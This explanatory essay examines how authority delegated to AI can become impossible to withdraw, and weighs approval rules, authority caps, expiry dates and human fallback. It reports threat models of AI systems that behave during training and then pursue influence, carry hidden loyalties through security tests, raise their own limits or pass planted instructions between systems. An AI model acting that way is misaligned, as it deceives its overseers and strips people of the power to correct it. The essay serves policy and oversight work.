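# Limits on Delegating Power to AI: Approval Rules, Authority Caps, Expiry Dates and Human Fallback

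## What is a granted-power catastrophe, and how could limits on delegation prevent it?

A granted-power catastrophe is large and lasting harm that an AI system causes through authority that people gave it and can no longer withdraw in practice. It can happen without people using AI as a weapon or AI systems abruptly taking control, the two dangers that much of the writing on AI risk concerns. A company, a ministry or an army hands over one task because the system does it well, then hands over another, and later finds that it cannot take them back. Limits on delegation are meant to keep these handovers reversible, through rules or technical bounds on which decisions an AI system may make, how large those decisions may be, and how long it may keep making them.

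Granted power is authority or control that people or institutions deliberately give an AI system, while seized power is control that a system obtains without authorisation. Suppose a grid operator, which balances a region's electricity supply and demand, appoints an AI system to run dispatch, deciding minute by minute which power stations generate and how much. This power is granted because the board approves the appointment, a contract describes it, and the system logs in with credentials the operator issued. At a second operator, an AI system bought to summarise maintenance reports seizes power by obtaining an engineer's credentials without permission and sending dispatch instructions.

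The commands that reach the power stations could be identical in the two cases. At the second operator, there is a breach that containment (isolation, access control, monitoring and other measures that stop a system from acting beyond its authorisation) could detect and close. At the first operator there is no breach, because access control is meant to admit the dispatch system. If that system does harm, the remedy has to lie in the terms of the grant.

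### Formal and real authority

In delegation, one party, the principal, hands a decision to another, the agent. Economists have studied for decades what goes wrong between the two, and *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) reviews that work and applies it to AI advice. Delegating saves the principal attention, but it is risky whenever the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the agent's conduct is hard to check. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its principals did not intend and would not endorse.

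In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. According to Park's summary, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. If the grid operator's rules require an engineer to sign each of 200 dispatch changes in a shift, but she has time to examine only ten, she has formal authority over all 200 decisions and real authority over about ten, because the system makes the other 190 choices.

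Real authority can also end up with a third party. Most organisations that use AI for advice buy it from a vendor, which fixes much of the system's behaviour in training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which a vendor fits a model to chosen values. In scenarios with two options, the later version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. A customer can reword its prompts but cannot change the training. Because the scenarios were invented, the results show how rigid the advice is but are weak evidence about who ends up in control of a working organisation. They do suggest that a manager who approves AI advice may be choosing from a range that the vendor has already narrowed.

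### The route from a useful grant to no recall

A grant of power can lead to catastrophe only if real authority moves to the AI system and stays there. This happens in five steps, which the dispatch system can illustrate.

1. A useful grant. The operator lets the system run dispatch on quiet nights. Fuel costs fall and nothing goes wrong.
2. Wider scope. On the strength of that record the operator adds the daytime hours, then the purchase of reserve power, then the choice of which districts lose supply first in a shortage. Each extension is small beside what the system already does, and nobody ever votes on the total.
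3. Dependence. The engineers who could dispatch by hand retire, and the operator trains no successors. Power stations and traders rebuild their own schedules around the system's speed.
4. Harmful use or drift. The system may have been misaligned from the start and act on it only now. Someone in charge may turn it to bad ends. Or its target may slowly part from what people need, as when it holds measured costs down by eating into spare capacity.
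5. No practicable recall. The operator still has every legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would black out the region, because nobody left can do the work.

The steps can happen in a different order (dependence can set in while the scope is still narrow), but without the last step the result is a damaging mistake that people can correct. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Paul Christiano named two obstacles to recall at the end of the process, when people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers: people would have no other options, and the system they had built could stop them. The dispatch example involves only the first obstacle, which is enough to prevent recall even if the machine doesn't resist.

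### Two accounts of how it could happen at scale

The failure of one dispatch system is a regional disaster. A larger catastrophe could follow if many grants of power to AI failed together, and the two best-known accounts of this disagree about whether any of the AI systems would have to be hostile.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes such a catastrophe in two parts, the first of which concerns measurement. Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crime, and badly on the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. As institutions hand more decisions to systems tuned by trial and error, the measures stop tracking the goals behind them. People notice and patch the measures for a while. Eventually the patching becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so they automate that as well, and the automated patching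 also ends up optimizing for something measurable. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

The second part adds systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training, because that is how it gets deployed, so a developer who selects for performance may select it along with the honest ones. Early on, it is useful and looks harmless, so people grant it influence. At some point society can no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail at the same time, and from then on the system has no more reason to behave. Christiano thought the most likely trigger was a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also described a version with no visible catastrophe, in which leaders keep their "nominal authority" but lose all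 real authority, and one day issue an order that the automated institutions ignore.

The post is an argument and offers no data. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. A reader who doubts that can reject the second part of the post, but the first part does not depend on it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power even if no AI system is hostile and each follows its instructions perfectly. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and they depend on people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds in which to spread. This dependence is easy to overlook because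 it has always been there. Labour has taken around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI systems do the work, the dependence weakens, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, as is often the case now in states funded by oil revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the steps from grant to dependence tend to follow automatically. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that do not. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers stop investing in the skill before the machine arrives, so the human fallback weakens early. The resulting loss of power could be relative, leaving people comfortable but without much say, or absolute, leaving them unable to secure food, land or energy.

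*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a broader worry than a granted-power catastrophe. People could lose bargaining power simply because wages collapse, even if no AI system holds any authority, and limits on delegation would do little about that. The limits address only the part of the argument that involves actual grants of decision-making power, though that is a large part.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four groups of remedies. The first would measure AI influence, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make or the amount they spend without supervision. The second would curb that influence through mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on autonomy in particular domains, restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and social norms that favour human control. The third would strengthen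 human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, requirements that people be able to understand AI outputs, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. The fourth is research into what they call "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and machines answerable to human values.

They acknowledge that these limits are weak. Restraining AI influence means giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to get round the rules. If only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies could end up in the places where people have the least say. They conclude that such limits "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps important ones on the way to something sturdier, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. But they are describing a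 process that runs across a whole civilisation over a long period. A limit might still hold in one control room or trading firm for ten years, and that would be worth having.

### Four families of limit

Mandatory human approval addresses harmful use or drift by putting a person between the system's choice and its effect. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. The strictest form is the reserved decision, which only a person may make, however capable the system is. Choosing which decisions to reserve requires separate criteria. Reserving a decision also blocks one way the system's scope can widen. The known weakness of approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Lack of time can have the same effect, as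 it did on the grid when the engineer signed 190 approvals without examining them.

An authority cap is a fixed limit on the size, rate or scope of what a system may do without further permission. The dispatch system might be free to move up to 50 megawatts in any five minutes but need permission to move more. Caps restrain the widening of scope because someone must openly decide to raise the limit each time. They also limit the damage from any single bad action and, unlike approval, do not rely on anyone paying attention at the time.

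Expiry and review apply after an AI's scope has widened but before the institution depends on it. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. This shifts the burden of argument from critics who want to end the power to supporters who want to keep it. Regular expiry also gives the institution practice in withdrawing powers, so that withdrawal becomes routine.

Human fallback capacity is the staff, skills, information and equipment needed to do a task without the AI system. It directly reduces dependence on the system and makes it practicable to recall the granted power at the end of the route to catastrophe. Approval rules, authority caps and expiry dates rely on it more than they may appear to. An engineer who has never dispatched power by hand is poorly placed to judge a dispatch plan, and a board that cannot run the grid without the system will renew the grant every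 time it expires, whatever the review finds. If an institution could afford only one of the four limits, the case for fallback capacity would be strong, but its cost recurs every year and it shows no visible benefit until something fails.

### How likely do experts think it is?

Estimates of the risk of a granted-power catastrophe come from judgement, because nobody has a record of past cases to count. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. One of these, loss of human agency and autonomy, is close to granted-power catastrophe. It is defined as people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control, with results that range from feeling disempowered to becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

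The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about. For loss of agency, 127 experts, or 46.7%, claimed expertise. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

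The panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for five, even assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Loss of agency was not one of the five, so its average was between roughly 5% and 10%. One expert gave it 10% without new mitigations and 5% with them, arguing that low-cost controls rarely address gradual disempowerment. Another expected the risk to be badly neglected until 2030 and suspected that those years might be the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes.

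The 5% to 10% estimate covers a wider category of harm than granted-power catastrophe and uses a lower threshold, so it should not be read as the probability of one. One expert justified a rating by pointing to suicides linked to emotional reliance on chatbots. A society can also lose $100 billion and recover, and the scale doesn't measure whether people could still take the authority back. The panel's estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts are risk specialists with no tested record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, as around 800 million deaths. The study is decent evidence that many specialists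 take the danger seriously over a short horizon, but it didn't ask which mitigations work, so it provides no evidence on whether approval rules or caps would reduce the danger.

### Would institutions correct bad delegation in time?

A natural objection is that people would notice. Unlike a seizure of power, a grant leaves a trail, such as a contract, a budget line and the name of the person who signed. The law also supports a grantor that wants the power back. Early failures will mostly be small, and institutions learn from small failures. States regulate markets, voters remove governments, and public opinion restrains both, so when one makes a mistake, others can resist it. The Delphi panel gives this view some support, since its experts expected that pragmatic efforts alone would lower the severity of all 24 risks. Even Christiano accepts that people will spot and fix the problems for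 a while.

Kulveit and colleagues give three replies to this objection. First, influence between institutions can run in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Second, using one institution to rescue another can weaken the rescuer. If a state hands out the wealth that AI produces, its citizens can come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Third, all the institutions face the same incentives to delegate at the same time, so none is exempt from the problem. Christiano adds that if people are good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so may lack the shock that would justify expensive precautions before a large one arrives.

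The tobacco example is evidence both for and against confidence in institutions, since governments did regulate the industry, but only after a long delay and a great many deaths. Late regulation still worked because governments still had the power to legislate once they had the political will. Bad delegation is different if dependence destroys the means of correction during the delay, which will vary between institutions. A grid operator that still drills its engineers in manual dispatch can correct a problem it notices late, but one that has let those engineers go cannot, however alert its regulator. Confidence in institutions supports the view that fairly modest limits on delegation would be enough, but not that limits are unnecessary, because setting a cap or an expiry date is one way an institution corrects itself.

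## Which decisions should be kept from AI systems?

An institution that reserved every decision for people would lose most of the benefit of using AI, and its staff would have little time for the important ones. It needs criteria for which decisions to reserve, and five are relevant: whether people can undo the decision, how much it affects, how long people have to correct it, whether many copies of one model would make the same mistake at once, and whether it lets the system change its own limits.

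### Five criteria

Whether a decision is irreversible depends on what people can do in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a loss of human influence as permanent only when people no longer have a realistic way to restore it. The paper applies this test to civilisation as a whole, but it also works for ordinary decisions.

Scale is the number of people or the amount of money that one decision affects, and it is the easiest criterion to write into a rule. Time for correction is the interval before an action's harm becomes irreversible. People have time to reconsider a payment that takes two days to settle, but not an instant one. An article on AIhub uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations where a system's autonomous actions outpace the means of assigning responsibility and remedying harm, and it lists speed of execution among the causes.

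A thousand copies of one model, given the same misleading input, tend to make the same mistake, whereas a thousand clerks make different ones. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may also become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same infrastructure or decision pipelines. The harm to consider is therefore what would follow if every copy made the error in the same week.

The last criterion is power over the system's own limits, meaning its budget, its permissions, and the people or programs that check it. The other four criteria measure how much harm a decision could do, and a change to these limits can make those assessments out of date. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, point out that it can be unclear whether an agent might devise a process that overrides a guardrail. This criterion also covers passing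 authority to other systems. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a framework for controlling what agents may do, defines five levels of autonomy and reserves the highest for systems that can delegate bounded authority to subordinates.

Three decisions show how the criteria work together.

| | A $40 refund | Disconnecting a city district | Raising the system's own spending cap by $1,000 |
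|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo it? | Yes, or the shop absorbs the loss | Power can return in hours, but a death on a home ventilator is permanent | Yes, until the system spends the money |
| Scale | One customer | Tens of thousands of homes | Small at first |
| Time for correction | Days | Minutes, sometimes seconds | Until the next purchase |
| Correlation | One trick could work at every shop with the same model | Several cities could go dark together | Every copy could raise its cap |
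| Power over its own limits | None | None directly | Direct |

A $40 refund doesn't need to be reserved for a human. But copies of a model can share the same weakness, so a customer who finds wording that persuades the model to refund something he never bought can publish it, and the trick may work everywhere. A daily cap on total refunds limits the losses and costs less than having a clerk check each one.

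The less time people have to correct an error, the stronger the reason to have a person decide, but the less likely that person is to decide in time. This complicates the otherwise clear case for reserving the decision to disconnect a district from the power grid. When a grid is seconds from a wider collapse, waiting for approval may black out the whole region. To avoid this, the operator can have people decide beforehand which districts lose power first and under what conditions. The system then follows that list when those conditions arise, and a person decides on any disconnection outside it.

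The $1,000 increase looks almost as harmless as the refund on the first four criteria. But an institution that lets a system raise its own cap doesn't have a cap, since the system could take the same small step a thousand times. The same holds if the system can add a permission or choose its auditor. A decision that loosens the system's own limits therefore belongs on the reserved list at any size. (A system that lowers its own cap is usually no threat to anyone.)

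### The kind of output and the degree of independence

These criteria weigh consequences, but the philosopher Scott Robbins focuses on the kind of output a machine produces. In *What machines shouldn't do* (Robbins, 2025), he argues that people should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines at all. A descriptive output reports how things are, such as that a bag contains a knife. An evaluative output passes judgement, such as that the man carrying the bag is suspicious. The judgement in a word like "suspicious" is easy to overlook because the word also describes. Much of the debate about meaningful human control, a phrase best known from arguments over autonomous weapons, concerns how to supervise a machine. Robbins thinks people should first decide whether the machine ought to produce that output.

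Robbins gives four reasons against letting machines evaluate. Nobody can establish how well a machine evaluates. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. A machine that evaluates could change people's values. And people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which contemporary AI cannot supply. An earlier version of the last point, from his doctoral thesis on machine learning and counterterrorism, appears in an interview in Delta, a Delft publication. There he argues that people should not delegate decisions that need an explanation, such as shooting someone or accusing them of fraud. The interview appeared the week after the Dutch government fell over a scandal in which officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of child benefit fraud, accusations that were very hard to contest because they came without reasons.

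The fourth reason is weaker than it was because language models can now generate long explanations for their outputs, although it is often doubtful that the stated reasons produced those outputs. The point about moral agency depends less on the technology. The larger problem is that Robbins's distinction isn't based on how much is at stake. Deciding whether a customer deserves a goodwill refund requires an evaluation, so he would keep that decision from the machine even if the refund were only $40. Yet a descriptive output can be extremely dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. Robbins's distinction is more useful within a decision that is already serious. For example,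 a dispatch system can identify which disconnections would stabilize the grid, while people decide whose supply matters most.

Limits can also depend on how independently a system acts. Mitchell and colleagues rank agents on a five-level scale. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between two paths. At the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints", and people no longer determine which functions exist. Below the fifth level, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders.

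Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, products and marketing claims to assess how greater AI autonomy affects 14 values. Some benefits grew with autonomy, such as assistance and efficiency, but so did the risks to safety, privacy and security. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and concluded that nobody should build fully autonomous systems. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it comes with artificial general intelligence, which might help with climate change or hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such a system should remain under some human control.

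Their review sets out arguments and does not measure how often harm occurs at each level. The scale also ranks agents by their control over a program, which is a poor guide to how much harm they could do. An agent whose only tool disconnects city districts sits two levels below the top, while one that writes code inside a sealed test machine ranks higher. A ban on the top level alone would still allow most grants of power. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

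Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They treat it as a choice, separate from how capable the agent is and which tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, and a far more capable one may have to consult its user before every step. Their five levels describe the user's role:

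- Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice and preferences.
- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- Observer: the user can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

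*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces such scales back to a ten-level one for remotely controlled undersea vehicles and adopts the five user roles.

Feng and colleagues propose enforcing the levels through autonomy certificates. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, with a documented case that it will behave at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and, if satisfied, issue a certificate naming the highest level permitted for that agent with those tools in that environment. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate could lapse and the developer would have to apply again. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it alone, then gradually add human help until it completed enough of its tasks.

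This is the most practical of the three proposals, because someone other than the developer checks the claim and a change of tools triggers a new check. It still needs to be used alongside the consequence criteria. Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also note that an agent that earns money by itself carries similar risks to one that does so after a single click of approval, even though their levels differ.

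### How small grants add up

A certificate covers one agent in one environment, and an official applying the five criteria judges one decision at a time. Suppose a city council lets its managers approve any AI system that spends less than $50,000 a month and whose actions staff can reverse within a day. Over three years, its departments approve 40 such systems. Each is below the spending threshold, but together they may spend almost $2 million a month.

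Delegating several powers to AI systems can be more dangerous than the risk of each power alone suggests. Suppose a council uses one system to draft tenders, another to score the bids and a third to release payments. When people do these jobs, a clerk who drafts a tender to suit a friend also needs the scorer and the paymaster to cooperate, which is why auditors insist on separate duties. If all three systems run on the same model, one flaw or planted instruction can carry a bad contract through every stage. If each stage misses one bad contract in 100, only one in a million would get past all three when the failures are independent, but as many as one in 100 could when the systems share a blind spot.

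Other systems sort residents' complaints and summarise reports for councillors, so the people who might have noticed the problem learn about it from the same model. By then the council has lost real authority over its purchasing, even though every manager obeyed the rule. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar hazard within a single agent, where operations that seem safe can combine to cause harm. When the operations belong to separate systems, responsibility is also hard to assign. The AIhub article calls this distributed causation, in which no single actor controlled every step.

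Accumulated delegation need not end in a permanent loss of power, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress. People may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. To find out whether it still has these, an institution needs an inventory of all the authority its AI systems hold. For each grant it would have to record:

- the decision, who granted it, and how much the system may do in one action and in a month;
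- the degree of independence, as a separate entry from the permission (under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* a system may have permission to take part in an action but only to propose it);
- any advice that shapes a human decision;
- the underlying model, its version and its vendor, including where several products contain the same one;
- any authority the system can pass on to other agents;
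- the other grants that connect with it, so that a whole process runs without a person who could refuse;
- who can change its budget, permissions and instructions, and whether any of its overseers is also an AI system;
- who would do the work if the institution withdrew the grant, and how soon they could start.

Institutions are most likely to leave advice off the list of decisions kept from AI, because on paper an adviser decides nothing. But Park points out that a system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority. He lists four ways AI support eases managers' work: sorting incoming cases, proposing options, summarizing long material, and letting managers test alternatives. The first three determine what a manager sees.

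With such an inventory, the council could require its elected members to approve any new grant, however small, that completes a chain. But the council would see only its own systems. If 300 other councils bought the same model, only the vendor or a national regulator could see the correlation. Informal advice would also be hard to record, since an employee can consult a chatbot without telling anyone.

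### When the machine decides better

Reserving a decision for people leads to worse outcomes if an AI system is better at making it. Feng and colleagues accept that human involvement can make results worse, for example when the information is too complex for the user to follow. Tiredness and mood also make people inconsistent in ways that machines are not. If an AI system could choose which districts to disconnect with fewer deaths than engineers could, more people would die if engineers kept that decision. The case for reserving a decision is weaker still if people mostly approve whatever the system recommends.

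One reply is that average performance is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the system saves two lives a year, but giving it the final say adds a one-in-500 chance each year of a failure that kills 1,000 people. The expected gain and loss are then equal. The system would still have a 99% chance of running for its first five years without such a failure, so a good record would not reveal the danger. Nobody knows the real probability, and this is the main source of disagreement. People who think a shared failure is very unlikely will see reserving the decision for humans as a waste of lives, while those who find one plausible will accept that loss as protection against it.

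Robbins would question whether "better" has a clear meaning here. A test can count deaths, but it can't score a machine's judgement about whether a dialysis clinic matters more than a water pumping station. Another argument, based on dignity, is that people lose something when they stop taking responsibility for their own society, even if the machine makes no mistakes. This argument carries some weight for decisions about sentencing or war, but very little for refunds.

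The objection succeeds against a long list of decisions reserved for people. Where errors are frequent, small and measurable, a system's record can show whether it does better than a person. If it does, requiring a human decision sacrifices lives or money for little protection. For graver decisions, an institution can often keep most of the benefit by letting the system recommend an action or carry out a plan that people made earlier. That leaves a short list of reserved decisions, from nuclear launch to any change to a system's own limits.

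### The people who keep the power

A limit on AI leaves the power with people, who may abuse it. An official who can disconnect a district might do it to punish its residents. If the AI system would have applied the rules evenly, reserving the decision for the official has made things worse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that wide delegation would make such abuse easier. Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Each of these groups can refuse, which is a check on power even under a dictator. AI systems that could do all this work would remove that check, and a very small group might then take over an established democracy.

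"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials could have exclusive access to AI that far exceeds human ability in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or cyberattack, and use it to gain power until a coup is possible. The argument is about systems more capable than people in most fields. No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument rests on reasoning about how coups work.

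People are an unreliable check on power. Soldiers and officials have taken part in many coups, and developers could in principle train an AI system to refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened conscript would. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to set and enforce rules against such misuse. They also want audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one party. But a trained refusal protects the public only while nobody can quietly remove it. Whoever can rewrite the system's instructions holds the power that the refusal was meant to check, so the rule about a system's own limits has to bind the people who control it as well, and no single person should be able to change those limits.

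A would-be usurper who relies on AI systems could also end up putting them in charge, because he has to trust them with force and information while cutting out the people who might have noticed that the systems were misaligned.

A rule that "a human must decide" is therefore too loose. A mayor who orders a dispatch system to cut power to an opposition district satisfies it. If the order must also go through a control-room engineer and a duty manager who answers to someone other than the mayor, either can refuse. Reserving a decision for humans guards against abuse only if the rule names several people who can refuse independently and the AI system cannot carry out the order without them.

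## Does requiring human approval keep people in control?

Human approval keeps people in control if the person approving can recognise a bad decision, has time to look for one, and can refuse it. Most approval rules guarantee only the right to refuse. Experiments and workplace records suggest that people who approve large volumes of machine output miss most of its serious errors. They seem to do better when they have only a few decisions to make and time to think about them.

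### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this double check.

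Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every decision, and it sets neither a minimum review time per case nor a share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could give its reviewers a clear screen, a training course and an override button, but only two minutes for each case. It is hard to establish whether that counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle the oversight requirement, because it depends partly on whether overseers stay alert to automation bias.

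These duties do not apply yet. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators said the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that installs a credit-scoring model in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 14.

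Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU privacy law already in force, gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The word "solely" appears to let an institution avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on credit scores from SCHUFA, a German agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank made the lending decision. The judges relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. They were also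 concerned that applicants would otherwise lose their right to meaningful information about how the score worked. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The court looked at what actually determined the decision and found that the score played a large part. Its ruling concerned a score that one company supplies to another, so it does not settle how often a bank's own employee must overrule the machine before her approval counts as a human decision. But a lender whose staff follow the machine almost every time cannot be confident that their approval takes its decisions outside Article 22. The rule may also change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators were still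 negotiating amendments to the GDPR after they had agreed on the AI Act delay.

In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. How much this protects workers depends on what "alone" means in practice. A manager who signs 50 dismissals in an afternoon on the recommendation of software has taken part in each one, but may have simply accepted the software's decisions.

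### Can reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restricted only decisions made "solely" by automated means. Among the stricter policies, Canada required a person to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems, and Washington State required "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that relied on facial recognition.

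Green found that the policies lacked empirical support, since the vast majority of research suggested that people could not reliably do the oversight required of them. Green also found that the policies could make matters worse by legitimising faulty tools. If a person will be checking the results, an agency may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise reject, and when the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green was writing about tools such as risk scores for criminal defendants, before chatbots and AI agents became common, but later research on newer systems has mostly supported the first finding.

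A mammography experiment shows how strong automation bias can be, even among specialists. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes how 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but accuracy among the most experienced still fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists may have been less careful in a study than they would be with patients. But about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and errors in a working system are usually rarer, which makes it easier for reviewers to stop looking for them.

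*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and the two working together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on whether people or the AI system did better alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better at the task were presumably also better at judging when to trust the AI system.

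The meta-analysis covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more decisions now probably resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. Most of the experiments also measured average accuracy, whereas an approval rule may exist to stop one disastrous decision in 10,000. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she catches that one. In working institutions, the share of serious errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on how many decisions they have to review.

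### What volume does to approval

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system that makes 2,000 decisions a day, and each decision needs approval from one of ten reviewers. If each reviewer works six hours a day, they have an average of 1.8 minutes for each decision. If 1% of the decisions are bad, the system makes 20 bad ones a day. Reviewers who catch 30% of these will stop six and approve 14. Each reviewer handles 200 decisions a day and catches about three bad ones a week, so most of the job is approving correct decisions.

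Now suppose the agency doubles the number of decisions without hiring anyone.

| Decisions a day | Time for each | Bad decisions | Share caught | Bad decisions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.8 minutes | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 4,000 | 54 seconds | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| 4,000 | 54 seconds | 40 | 15% | 34 |

If the reviewers somehow stay as accurate in half the time, twice as many bad decisions get through. If their catch rate also halves, almost two and a half times as many get through. The agency could hire ten more reviewers to restore the original 1.8 minutes per decision, but 28 bad decisions a day would still get through because the system would be making twice as many bad decisions. In all these cases, the rule that a person must approve every decision stays the same.

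Something similar happened at a software company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company nearly reached its goal after ten months. By then the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

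The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. People did about as much careful reviewing as before, but it covered a smaller part of the work. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

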